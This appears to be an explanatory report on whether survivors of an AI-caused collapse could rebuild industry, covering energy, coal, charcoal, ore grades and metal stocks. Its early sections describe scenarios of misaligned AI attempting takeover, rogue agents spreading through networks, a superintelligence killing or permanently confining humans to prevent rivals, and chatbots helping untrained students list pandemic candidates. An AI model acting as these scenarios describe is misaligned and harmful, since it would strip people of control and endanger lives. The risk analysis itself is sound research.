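# Could a civilization set back by an AI catastrophe reindustrialize and avoid repeating it?

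## What the question asks and which AI catastrophes leave survivors

Researchers who study global catastrophes distinguish disasters that would kill everyone from those that would wreck industrial society but leave some people alive. AI could plausibly cause either. If people survived, how much of its future humanity lost would depend on whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild an industrial civilization and whether they would then build dangerous AI again.

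Few people had worked on the first question in any detail before Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who came to it from the study of nuclear war. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of expert interviews, she recounts deciding that a nuclear winter (years of cold after smoke from burning cities blocks the sun) was very unlikely to cause extinction, then realizing she had no idea whether a collapse of civilization would be as bad as extinction in the long run. If survivors nearly always rebuild, a collapse is terrible for the people who live through it but a temporary setback for later generations. If they never rebuild, the long-run loss is close to that of extinction. The second question complicates the hopeful case, because a civilization that fully rebuilds also returns to the point where it went wrong.

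In this report, *collapse* means a large and lasting loss of a society's industry, institutions and ability to organize, with many people still alive. A *catastrophic setback* is a catastrophe that sets civilization's technology back by at least a hundred years. *Recovery* means regaining roughly the technology people had before the collapse, and *reindustrialization* is the part of recovery that goes from farming and hand crafts to powered machines, bulk metals and electricity. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The *time of perils* is the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe, and a *rerun* is going through that period a second time after a setback.

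The hundred-year line is somewhat arbitrary. If a catastrophe struck ten years after people first built AI capable of causing it, losing fifteen years of technology would put them back before that point, and they would face the same risk again with their factories still standing. The line is more useful for identifying cases in which people would have to rebuild industry itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines collapse in nearly the same way, without a numerical threshold, and separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can ever reverse it. Recovery, in the paper's sense, requires enough capacity to support a viable human future, but not a return to the old technology. Societies might stay below their old capacities for centuries and still be able to restore them, so a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery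 will never come. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent must explain what would prevent recovery.

### Hoyle's one-chance claim

The astronomer Fred Hoyle had offered such an account decades earlier in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964). He argued that humanity had used up, or soon would use up, the physical resources needed to reach high technology. "With coal gone, oil gone, high-grade metallic ores gone", no species could do it again, however competent. He was answering people who supposed that if humanity failed, some other species would develop intelligence and take over. He called the climb to high technology "a one-shot affair" and expected the same of every other planetary system.

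The argument is that a later society would need industry to get the materials for industry. The first industrial societies grew on fuel and ore that people could reach with simple tools. They then emptied the easy deposits and moved on to deeper and poorer ones, which miners can work only with industrial machines.

Hoyle wrote that we "have, or soon will have" exhausted these things, so part of his claim was a forecast that geologists can check. He was also writing about a new species starting from nothing. His argument could be right about that species but wrong about the descendants of human survivors, who would start with crops, livestock, language, probably some books, and enormous quantities of refined metal in abandoned cities.

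### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Killing every human is hard. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization, describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to determine whether an AI could exterminate humanity if it tried. They found that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and scattered and the warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team did find ways an AI could kill everyone, including a combination of engineered pathogens, if something also reached the communities that had isolated themselves.

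Many such attempts would fail to meet that condition. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would have to keep running without human support, because it would need to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. An AI that brought down the power grid before it could maintain its own power plants and replace its own chips would cut off its own supply of electricity and hardware. This is one plausible way a takeover could fail. *Takeover* here means that misaligned AI systems, which act against their makers' intentions, seize effectively all power. In a failed attempt, they do enormous damage and then lose or stop working.

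Weaker systems might do more of this damage than stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a less powerful AI would find it harder to be sure of taking over without killing many people, and that failed attempts along the way could also kill many.

The defenders could add to the damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought current capabilities would not be enough. Some thought that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread through so many systems. Participants also favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an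 AI, and blaming the wrong one could turn a cyberattack into a nuclear war. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer examined three ways the United States might fight an AI that had spread around the world: specialized AI tools, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can disable electronics and power grids. The last two would take away systems that industrial society depends on.

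Researchers know little about how much further society would break down after that. Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told 80,000 Hours that researchers understand the immediate effects of nuclear weapons fairly well but have done almost no work on what happens when power, banking, water and trade fail together.

AI could also lead to collapse without any takeover attempt, by making it easier for people to start a war or an engineered pandemic. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, in the same compilation, describes asking students without scientific training to use chatbots to find out how one might cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had a list of four of the most dangerous candidate viruses. This was in the time of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The exercise did not test whether the students could have made or released a virus. Esvelt also distinguishes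 people who want to kill everyone from people who want to bring down civilization. If the second group succeeded, the result would be a collapse with survivors. The evidence on war is thinner. RAND researchers have described six ways AI could cause a major war, but judged that it probably will not.

Collapse could also come slowly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes, which happen in a single overt event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions interact over time until they cross critical thresholds. She writes about existential catastrophe, but the contrast also applies to recoverable collapse. For example, humanity might survive the arrival of advanced AI after some bad scares, and a popular movement might win a lasting ban on it and grow suspicious of high technology in general. If birth rates also kept falling,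 then over a few centuries chip factories could close and technical schools empty, until a population of a few hundred million could no longer run what its ancestors built. This scenario is speculative and requires several trends to continue for a very long time. It is also the only route on which people would have deliberately rejected AI before the collapse, which matters for whether they would repeat the error.

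### If the takeover succeeds

None of this applies in the same way if the AI takes over. Forecasters who doubt that AI could cause extinction often point to remote populations, which an AI might leave alone because they pose no threat. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from the educational site AISafety.info, notes that such survivors pose no threat as long as they do not start rebuilding civilization, which implies that rebuilding would put them in danger.

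Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. Killing them looks easier than watching them forever. The AISafety.info article adds that survivors would not last even if the AI ignored them, because the AI's industry could keep doubling in size until waste heat, or the diversion of sunlight, made the Earth unlivable.

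The best reply is that an AI would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep humans alive and under control. A commenter answering Soares estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have almost no chance of serious trouble from humans. Another notes that assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person would take few resources. Greenblatt makes a similar calculation about industrial growth: keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, losing it under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI with even a slight preference for human survival might accept that loss. He guesses that a successful takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. These numbers are rough, and he calls his notes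 low-effort. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back rather than simply die as a by-product of the AI's industrial growth.

The argument that an AI could spare humans using few resources seems strong against the claim that everyone would certainly die, but it gives much less reason to expect recovery. Guards that took few resources to run would let an AI tolerate living humans by stopping them from building a competitor. Soares mentions the possibility of a humanity "shackled forever to a low tech level", though he thinks it unlikely, and a reply to him said that an AI could avoid even that with few resources. That may be true, but industry would then return only with the AI's permission. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that he counts life at the behest of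 an AI as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies. Survivors also couldn't repeat the mistake, because the first superintelligence would still be in charge. They could rebuild freely, and risk repeating it, almost only in cases where the AI loses or breaks down, or where it was only a tool that humans used or a provocation they responded to.

### Three depths of setback

How far a society falls depends on more than the death toll. Rodriguez worked with three main scenarios. In one, half of all people die but buildings and machines stay intact, as in a severe pandemic. In another, nuclear war and famine kill 90 percent, damage infrastructure and disturb the climate for five to ten years. The worst combines nuclear and biological weapons and leaves about 800,000 people alive. She later added a case in which the climate stays damaged for thousands of years. Rebuilding depends on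 which skills and systems still work among the survivors, and it helps to distinguish three depths of collapse on that basis.

The shallowest collapse is the loss of grids and world trade. Hundreds of millions or billions of people survive, including most kinds of specialist. Machines still exist but stand idle because they lack power, fuel and imported parts. Paper libraries are intact, and most hard drives remain readable for some years. Rodriguez describes a "grace period" in which survivors live on leftovers such as food in shops, petrol in filling stations and, in places, water that flows by gravity. Its length depends on the death toll. The world stores a few months of food for its present population, which would last years if 99 percent of people had died, but so few survivors would be less likely to keep the skills that industry needs. Whether this collapse amounts to a catastrophic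 setback depends on whether people restart the grids before machines decay and specialists die.

Working AI is also likely only at this depth. A hydroelectric dam or a field of solar panels could keep some computers running, and a model on one of them could explain how to rewind a generator or make an antibiotic. But those computers could also hold copies of whatever caused the catastrophe. If rogue agents had spread as widely as they did in the RAND exercise, engineers reconnecting a network might restart them, and survivors would have to decide which old computers to trust, with few ways to check.

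Below that is a return to pre-industrial farming. Around 1800 the world fed roughly a billion people without engines or synthetic fertilizer, so a large population could live this way, though a severe enough catastrophe would leave a far smaller one. Rohlfing imagines something similar, a nuclear war that erases the gains made since the Industrial Revolution, with no certainty of recovering them along the same path. Smiths and millers can work, scrap steel is available, and modern machinery is mostly a source of materials. Books survive where someone has kept them dry and still reads them, but digital records are gone because unpowered drives lose their data or seize up within years or decades. No AI runs, either as a helper or as an active danger, because chips and circuit boards age and nobody can make new ones. People still know, from books or stories, that such machines were once built.

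The deepest setback is a return to foraging. Before agriculture, the planet supported at most a few million people, and only thousands might survive a setback this deep. Vermeer estimates that the species would need at least a few thousand people to recover. Survivors would have no machines, though they could hammer leftover metal into blades. Some books might survive, but after a few generations without schools nobody could read them or would recognize a computer. People would probably return to foraging only if the climate made crops fail for generations, because farming is one of the most widespread human skills and seed is everywhere. Rodriguez's long-lasting case is therefore the one to worry about here.

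Rodriguez stresses that any catastrophe that spares some people will be uneven, and that society might fall apart on one continent and carry on nearly unaffected on another. In some of her scenarios, New Zealand, Tasmania and Chile are candidates for carrying on. A single region that kept its power stations and engineers would change the prospects both for reindustrializing and for avoiding another AI catastrophe, because its neighbors could relearn industry from people still practicing it, and its own computer scientists might never have stopped work.

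## Energy for industry without easily mined coal and oil

Survivors' descendants would again have to find energy for industry, except in any region that kept its power stations. They would use some of it for motion (pumping, grinding, spinning, hauling) and a little for light, but most of the difficulty would be in producing heat. A blast furnace, which turns ore into liquid iron, runs at more than 1,500 °C. Cement kilns reach about 1,450 °C, glass furnaces are about as hot, and even common brick needs 900 °C or more.

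Motion and light are easier because people can get both from a turning shaft, and wind and falling water turned shafts long before anyone built a steam engine. The shaft can generate electricity by spinning a magnet inside a coil of wire. Rodriguez mentions researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would light a village but meet little of an ironworks' energy needs. Making a tonne of pig iron, the crude metal from a blast furnace, takes about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal even in an efficient modern plant, and that much charcoal holds nearly 6,000 kilowatt-hours of heat. The windmill's yearly output therefore equals the fuel for eight or nine tonnes of iron, while a single charcoal furnace in eighteenth-century England could make several hundred tonnes a year.

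Turning electricity into furnace heat is also awkward, but steelmakers already melt scrap by the hundred tonnes in electric arc furnaces, whose graphite electrodes wear away slowly enough to be worth replacing. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* therefore overstates the problem when it says that an electric element hot enough to melt steel would itself melt, a difficulty that burning fuel avoids. Ore is harder to process than scrap because its iron is combined with oxygen. In a blast furnace, the fuel provides both the heat and the carbon that strips the oxygen away. Early in the twentieth century, some Swedish and Norwegian ironworks used hydroelectric power for the heat and added charcoal or coke (coal baked until it is nearly pure carbon) only for the chemistry. Another society could do the same once it had large generators and electrodes, but it would need some industry to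 make those.

### Dartnell's case

Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a popular manual for rebuilding technology from scratch. In his 2015 Aeon essay "Out of the Ashes", he asked whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels. In the part excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), he suggests that powering machines and transport would be fairly manageable. People could connect generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, progress to turbines and dams, and run trains and trams on the electricity, largely skipping the combustion engine. He concludes that they would still have to burn something for heat.

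Dartnell considers sunlight as an alternative and mostly rejects it. Solar panels need silicon about as pure as that in computer chips, so he told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he could not convince himself a society could leap straight to them. It would need advanced industry, and the energy to run it, before it could make its first panel. Panels left over from before the collapse would help for a while. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) reports from his essay that they lose about 1 percent of their output a year, and Dartnell expects them to be useless after a few generations. At that rate a panel would still produce about half its original power after seventy years, so broken seals and corroded contacts would probably cause most panels to fail sooner. Mirrors are a better prospect because they are chemically simple to make. A field of mirrors could boil water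 for a steam turbine or heat molten salt, but reaching blast furnace temperatures this way is difficult, and mirrors only work where the sun is reliable.

The remaining fuel is wood, which can be made into charcoal. Workers stack logs, cover them with earth and let them smolder for days, which drives off water and gases and leaves a light fuel that burns hot enough to smelt metal. Ironmakers everywhere used charcoal before coal, and some in Brazil still do, feeding blast furnaces with charcoal from plantations of fast-growing eucalyptus. Dartnell relies on the Brazilian case because it shows that charcoal iron can be a large modern industry.

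Wood can also run engines. When heated with too little air to burn fully, it gives off a mixture of carbon monoxide, hydrogen and methane that can fuel a petrol engine. Swedes drove on this wood gas during the Second World War. Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, tested whether ordinary cars could use it to make electricity after a disaster that destroyed the grid. They jacked up a 2004 Ford Falcon, took off its rear wheels and ran a shaft from one hub to a woodchipper, and later to a generator. The car sustained 20 kilowatts. They estimated that gas from the chips would contain 3.7 times the energy the engine used to cut them. But that figure is based on 700 grams of chips and excludes the energy needed for felling, hauling and drying, and the car ran on petrol throughout. They also estimated that about 13 million such cars could power the world's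 water treatment, which uses 4 percent of global electricity. That could matter greatly in the mildest kind of collapse, when the cars still exist, but it would help much less if people had to build their own engines.

Dartnell worries most about the land needed to grow wood for fuel. In the closing part of the essay, reposted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he writes that an acre of broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's grows four or five tonnes of fuel a year. Foresters can sustain this indefinitely by coppicing, which means cutting trees such as ash or willow down to the stump and letting them regrow for five to fifteen years. Pre-industrial Britain already coppiced but still ran short of wood, because a growing population needed more fuel and more farmland from the same land. From the mid-sixteenth century the British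 turned to coal, which supplied heat that would otherwise have required more woodland, without taking fields out of use. Dartnell equates a year's growth on one hectare of coppice with five to ten tonnes of coal.

He also questions whether, without cheap coal, anyone would have kept the early steam engines running long enough to improve them. They wasted enormous amounts of fuel, which people tolerated because the first commercial one, in 1712, pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was almost free. This seems to me the weakest of his worries when applied to survivors, who might have drawings of a good engine, or a rusted one to copy. He partly accepts that. But the Long Now Foundation quotes him as saying that the wood-and-electricity route requires people who can build efficient turbines and engines, and that this knowledge might be lost.

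Asked whether industry could arise without fossil fuels, Dartnell answers "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The most likely places would be parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast streams for electricity and large forests for heat, and progress would be slow. His caution fits the work of historians such as John Nef and Edward Wrigley, who attributed the original Industrial Revolution to coal. However, Turnbull (2021), in *Energy, history, and the humanities*, argues against treating energy history as destiny.

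Oil gets less attention than coal, and I think rightly, because Britain had been industrializing for about a century before anyone drilled for oil in quantity. Dartnell expects oil to be much scarcer than coal, since drillers have taken the crude that flows easily and refinery stocks might leak or burn before anyone could use them. A shortage would matter later, in road transport, shipping and farm machinery. Electric railways could cover part of that need and alcohol from crops or wood a little more, though Rodriguez notes that keeping even one car running on alcohol would take an immense amount of land.

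### How much forest iron needs

The land problem is easy to put into numbers, at least for iron:

forest area = iron output × charcoal per tonne of iron × wood per tonne of charcoal ÷ annual wood growth per hectare

Britain made about 2.25 million tonnes of pig iron in 1850, nearly all of it with coal. Old charcoal furnaces burned around two tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron, and making each tonne of charcoal in earth-covered stacks took around six tonnes of wood. Britain would therefore have needed about 27 million tonnes of wood a year to make the same amount of iron with charcoal. At Dartnell's growth rate of about 11 tonnes per hectare a year, that much wood would have required about 2.5 million hectares of trees. Brazil makes roughly 7 million tonnes of iron a year with charcoal, using better furnaces, better kilns and faster-growing trees. Apart from Dartnell's growth rate, the inputs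 are round figures, so the land estimate is rough.

| | Britain 1850, old methods | Britain 1850, Brazilian furnaces and kilns | Brazil today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (million tonnes a year) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 7 |
| Charcoal per tonne of iron (tonnes) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wood per tonne of charcoal (tonnes) | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wood growth (tonnes per hectare a year) | 11 | 11 | 20 |
| Forest needed (million hectares) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

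With the old methods, Britain would have needed 2.5 million hectares of managed woodland for its pig iron, which is more than a tenth of Great Britain and about twice the woodland it had. Dartnell's rate of tree growth is also high for the period. If the trees grew half as fast, the area needed would double to nearly a quarter of the island.

The middle column is more encouraging. With the same island and the same trees, the forest needed is a fifth of the size because the furnaces and kilns waste less. Some of that gain comes from knowledge that would fit in a book. For example, preheating the air that goes into the furnace saves a lot of fuel, but ironmakers only started doing it in the late 1820s. Brazil gets a further advantage from its climate and from decades of plant breeding, and its plantations also depend on fertilizer, tractors and diesel trucks. Survivors' results would probably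 fall between the first two columns, moving closer to the second as they relearned.

A smaller population would need less forest to make iron. Great Britain had about 21 million inhabitants in 1851. A population a tenth of that size, making as much iron per person with efficient furnaces, would need about 50,000 hectares of forest, a square roughly 22 kilometers on a side. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that farmland abandoned after a catastrophe would return to forest within a decade or two, without anyone planting trees. He added that this relief would be temporary, because the population would grow back, farmers would clear the new forests, and people would reach the same limit as Elizabethan England.

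Ironmaking was only one use of coal. Rodriguez's figures imply that Britain mined about 50 million tons of coal in 1850. At Dartnell's figure of five to ten tonnes of coal per hectare of coppice, replacing all of it would take 5 to 10 million hectares, between a fifth and nearly half of Great Britain. No country could do that and also feed a dense population by pre-industrial farming. Charcoal could therefore support a substantial iron industry, producing rails, tools, boilers and machine parts, in a thinly populated and well-wooded country, but it could not also provide a growing population with cheap heat for other uses such as making brick, cement and glass and warming houses. For that, people would need either coal or a lot of hydroelectricity.

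### Coal within reach of hand tools

A rebuilding civilization might well have coal. Dartnell's essay assumes there is none, as a thought experiment about a collapse a century or two from now or about people who live far from any deposit. When 80,000 Hours asked him about the actual world, he said that plenty of coal remains and that people could reach it by open-cast mining, which means removing the ground above a seam and digging from the top. Hoyle's premise that coal has gone, or soon will be, is wrong about the present.

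*Coal explained*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts the world's proved coal reserves at 1,161 billion short tons at the end of 2021 (a short ton is about 0.9 tonnes). The United States, Russia, Australia, China and India hold three quarters of these reserves. The Energy Institute (2024) gives a nearly identical total, with about 754 billion tonnes of hard coal and 320 billion of lower-rank coal, which gives less heat. EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2024* puts US surface-minable coal at 144.9 billion short tons at the start of 2025, of which miners could recover 104.6 billion.

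Rodriguez illustrated this abundance with the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming. She wrote that it produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, double what all of Great Britain produced in 1850, and that because it is a surface mine, people could reach the coal "without particularly advanced technology". She wrote this in a draft from 2019 and 2020, under Dartnell's supervision, and later released it with a warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. By 2023, the mine's output had fallen to 62 million short tons, according to EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2023*. That is still more than Britain produced in 1850.

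The output of Wyoming's North Antelope Rochelle mine shows how much coal is there, but very little about how much people could dig without diesel. Mines like this one run on explosives, giant excavators and trucks that carry hundreds of tonnes at a time. In 2024, 16,303 miners at US surface mines produced 306 million short tons, or nearly 19,000 tons each (National Mining Association, 2025). A British miner in 1850, working mostly with a pick, raised perhaps 250 or 300 tons a year. At that rate, survivors would need over 200,000 people to match North Antelope Rochelle's output, plus farmers to feed them and some way to carry the coal out.

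Survivors could dig coal by hand where it lies near the surface. If a seam is three meters thick and lies under ten meters of soil, each square meter of ground covers about four tonnes of coal, so a digger has to move about two and a half cubic meters of soil per tonne. A laborer with a shovel and barrow can move around five cubic meters a day, so clearing the soil for one tonne takes half a day. If breaking and lifting the coal takes the other half, each worker produces about a tonne a day, which is in the same range as the British miners. A tonne of good coal gives off about 25 gigajoules, roughly ten thousand times the two or three megajoules of physical work a laborer does in a day. Stripping the same seam by hand would be hopeless if it lay under fifty meters of rock.

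At that depth hand miners would tunnel, as the British mostly did. "Surface-minable" coal is therefore not the same as coal that people could mine by hand. Some surface coal lies under far too much rock to strip with shovels, while some coal that the EIA counts as underground can be reached from the side of a hill, where people can follow the seam inward and let the water drain out by itself. Below the level of natural drainage they would need pumps, which horses or waterwheels can drive to a modest depth. For deeper mines they could use the steam engine of 1712, which is crude enough for an ironworking society to copy and can burn the coal it helps to raise.

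The share of coal that people could mine by hand is a guess, because the EIA's reserve base counts what engineers can mine with modern equipment. Geologists could resolve much of this uncertainty by mapping how much coal lies within, say, fifteen meters of the surface or is exposed on a hillside. Early miners also took the best outcrops first wherever they settled. But the share need not be large. If only 1 percent of recoverable US surface coal were within reach of simple tools, that would be a billion short tons, or about twenty years of mining at Britain's 1850 rate, and a young industry would start far below that rate. By the time that coal ran out, the industry could have steam pumps and explosives to reach more.

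Location would matter more than the total. A third of the surface-minable US coal is in Montana, far from any port and from the densest farmland. Much of the coal in the northern plains is also of lower rank, and the EIA points out that its low heating value makes it expensive to haul, even by rail. Low-rank coal also makes poor coke, so people there might keep smelting iron with charcoal and burn the coal under boilers and in brick kilns. Illinois, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia together have over 41 billion short tons of surface-minable coal, mostly of higher rank, next to good farmland and navigable rivers. I would guess that a coal-fired reindustrialization of North America would begin there. Dartnell mentions China and Russia as other places with a lot of coal near the surface.

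### Buying mines or storing coal

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* for leaving fossil fuels in the ground, partly so that a collapsed civilization could use them to rebuild. He suggested that philanthropists might buy a coal mine and close it. The economist Alex Tabarrok had noticed a mine on sale for only $7.8 million.

Halstead (2022), in *Should we buy coal mines?*, spent about fifty hours researching whether to buy coal mines, talked to more than ten experts and recommended against it. The asking price leaves out most of the cost. A buyer has to restore the land, at around $10,000 an acre in the United States, and the owner of the coal will want compensation for lost royalties. Halstead estimated that Tabarrok's mine would require more than $100 million, one of the country's thirty largest mines over $500 million, and North Antelope Rochelle upwards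 of $6 billion. There are also legal obstacles, since companies that lease coal on US federal land must mine it or lose the lease. Private owners have no such rule but tend to make their deals privately. When Greenpeace tried to bid for a German mine, the government excluded it.

Halstead also saw a trade-off that is hard to avoid. Where coal is in decline, a mine is cheap because little of its coal would be dug anyway, so closing it achieves little. Where the coal would certainly be dug, as in Australia, governments want the mining to go ahead. A commenter who seemed to know the industry replied that Halstead had priced the wrong mines. Undeveloped deposits that are unprofitable at current prices might cost $10 million to $100 million for a billion tonnes, with no land to restore, and an owner could file plans every year without ever starting to mine. Halstead answered that such coal was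 the most likely to stay in the ground without help. I think his answer holds for climate purposes. It is less clear for recovery, because a deposit that is unprofitable now might be worth mining in eighty years, though a donor could also wait to buy it.

Most of the discussion was about carbon emissions, but one commenter estimated the benefit for recovery. The steps were:

1. Take a 2 percent chance of collapse in the relevant period, and a 5 percent chance that industry never returns after one. Multiplied, that is a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent loss.
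2. Suppose that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove a twentieth of this risk, or 50 in a million.
3. Suppose that people will otherwise leave only 5 percent of mineable coal. Saving another 1 percent is then a fifth of a doubling, and coal is perhaps half of the useful fuel, so the gain is about 5 in a million.
4. Saving that 1 percent would cost about $500 billion, because higher prices would bring out coal elsewhere.

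By this estimate, each billion dollars spent buying coal to keep it in the ground reduces risk by one in a hundred million. By the same rough method, government spending on clean-energy research did twenty times better, since it leaves coal in the ground as a side effect. All of these numbers are guesses, and one commenter replied that the estimate was still too optimistic. The commenter was thinking of a collapse more than fifty years away, mostly in worlds where advanced AI comes very late. The case for buying coal is weaker still for an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, because nearly all of the coal would be there whether or not anyone had bought it.

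With a stockpile, survivors would not have to mine coal. In *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes*, the blog Cold Button Issues proposed that the federal government buy and store coal, as it does petroleum. All the coal that US mines produced in 2020 would have cost about $17 billion at the mine. The blog makes a good argument that mined coal is better than buried coal because survivors may not manage to restart an industry that now depends on machines. The plan would also put miners and environmentalists on the same side politically.

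A year of US output was about 535 million short tons, or some ten years' worth at Britain's 1850 rate, so stockpiling that much would be a serious head start. Commenters objected that large piles of coal can catch fire and that government buying would raise the price and cause more mining. I would add that survivors would burn the coal for heat in their first winters, and probably should, which would leave less for later generations to smelt iron. A smaller store next to an ironworks, with instructions, might do more good than a vast one, though nobody seems to have estimated its cost.

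### Further mining and the spread of renewables

How much of this coal remains will depend on when the collapse comes. EURACOAL's *Coal use worldwide* puts world reserves at over a hundred years of current production, but the figure varies widely by region. US recoverable reserves would last about 422 years at the 2022 rate, while the Energy Institute estimates 78 years for Asia and the Pacific at the 2020 rate. Miners also take the shallow coal faster. In 2024, surface mines produced 60 percent of US coal from less than a third of the country's reserve base, though recoverable surface coal there would still last more than three centuries at that year's rate. Descendants of survivors in parts of Asia could face something much closer to Hoyle's picture by 2100.

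Renewable power makes that less likely by reducing demand for coal, though slowly and unevenly. OK Energy Today's *Report shows US production of coal has declined* (2025) puts US production in 2023 at less than half its 2008 peak, but President Trump signed an order in 2025 to raise it. Enerdata's 2026 review describes renewables as surging worldwide and fossil fuels as still dominant. If governments held warming to 1.5 °C, about nine tenths of known coal would stay in the ground, compared with the 5 percent in the commenter's estimate.

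The build-out would also change what survivors inherit. A dam can stand for a century or more, and survivors could repair its turbines or replace them with simpler ones to get the steady electricity that Dartnell's Scandinavian route needs. Wind turbines would stop within decades for lack of parts, but survivors could remove their generators and drive them with waterwheels. Solar panels would gradually produce less power. Of these sources, only hydroelectric power could directly provide furnace heat, and only where there is enough of it to run arc furnaces.

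A society that rebuilt on coal would use up the shallow seams, as the first one did. Rodriguez thought there was probably enough accessible coal for one recovery or even a few, but was much less sure there would be enough after many collapses. If a second AI catastrophe caused another collapse, the survivors' descendants would be left with deeper coal and would need more energy from forests and rivers.

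## Metals, chemicals and computer chips after the richest ores are gone

Hoyle also listed high-grade metallic ores among the vanishing resources, and he was closer to the truth about them than about coal. Miners have dug out much of the rich copper that people could once reach with hand tools. But using copper in a power line doesn't destroy it the way burning destroys coal. Most of the metal is still above ground, already refined, and survivors would find a lot of it where they lived.

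### Ore grade

Ore grade is the share of an ore's weight that is useful metal. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) gives typical grades of 20 to 60 percent for iron and aluminium, about 1 percent for copper, and parts per million for gold. To get a tonne of copper from 2 percent ore, miners have to dig and crush 50 tonnes of rock. At 0.5 percent they need 200 tonnes, plus whatever barren rock lies on top. Poorer ore also tends to hold its metal in smaller grains, so mills have to grind it finer.

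Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016), in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs*, start from a simple formula for this:

E = a + b/G

E is the energy needed to mine and concentrate a kilogram of copper, G is the grade, b reflects the energy spent on each tonne of ore, and a is a fixed minimum. If a is small, halving the grade doubles the energy. Operating data they cite from eight mines fit this well, with about 18 megajoules per kilogram at 1 percent and 72 at 0.25 percent. In their own statistical fit to 28 mining operations, energy rises much faster as the grade falls, from 52 megajoules at 0.5 percent to 255 at 0.3 percent for surface mines 300 meters deep. That fit probably overstates the barrier, since Philibert and Arndt list a Swedish mine working 0.25 percent ore among the industry's best performers on emissions.

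According to the *XXXI International Mineral Processing Congress 2024 Proceedings* (2024), American and Australian mines worked ore containing 2 to 4 percent copper at the start of the twentieth century. The world average is now 0.62 percent, and the US average is 0.34 percent. Yet the energy needed to produce copper has hardly changed. Philibert and Arndt report that a tonne of pure copper took about 70 gigajoules in 1930, from 1.7 percent ore, and 69 in 2010, from 0.7 percent ore.

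Some researchers conclude that better technology has made up for poorer ore. That is reassuring for people worried about copper for wind turbines, but much less so for survivors, who would have the poor ore without the technology. Modern copper mining relies on huge open pits, electric mills, and flotation, in which air bubbles lift finely ground copper minerals out of a slurry. Without these, people working average American ore would have to break nearly 300 tonnes of hard rock for each tonne of copper and then grind it to powder.

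Some better copper ore remains. Poland's ore averages about 1.5 percent copper, but its mines are as deep as 1,348 meters. In the copper belt of Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, weathered ore near the surface contains malachite, a green mineral that people can smelt with charcoal. Survivors elsewhere would have to trade for copper or salvage it from ruins.

Iron is different because it is so abundant. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts world resources at more than 900 billion tonnes of ore containing more than 260 billion tonnes of iron. The average grade is about 29 percent, so a tonne of iron takes three or four tonnes of ore. The easy deposits are gone in some places, and what remains in the United States is mostly taconite, a hard, low-grade rock that must be crushed and enriched before smelting. But a small ironworks needs only a few thousand tonnes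 of ore a year, which could come from deposits far too small for a modern mining company. The supply of charcoal or coal would limit ironmaking more than the supply of ore.

### Metal already above ground

*Metal Stocks in Society* (Graedel 2010), a report from the UN Environment Programme's resource panel, gathers 54 studies of the metal in society. The table gives its estimates of metal in use, in kilograms per person, based mostly on data from 2000 to 2006.

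| | World | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 2,200 | 7,000–14,000 | 2,000 |
| Copper | 35–55 | 140–300 | 30–40 |
| Aluminium | 80 | 350–500 | 35 |

These numbers come from different studies and are slightly inconsistent. The iron figures for richer and poorer countries imply a world average above the reported 2,200 kilograms. The iron figures are also out of date. According to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), manufacturers and builders put 209 kilograms of steel per person into new products in 2025 alone. Multiplying the old world average by the population at the time gives about 14 billion tonnes of iron in use, and today's total must be well above that.

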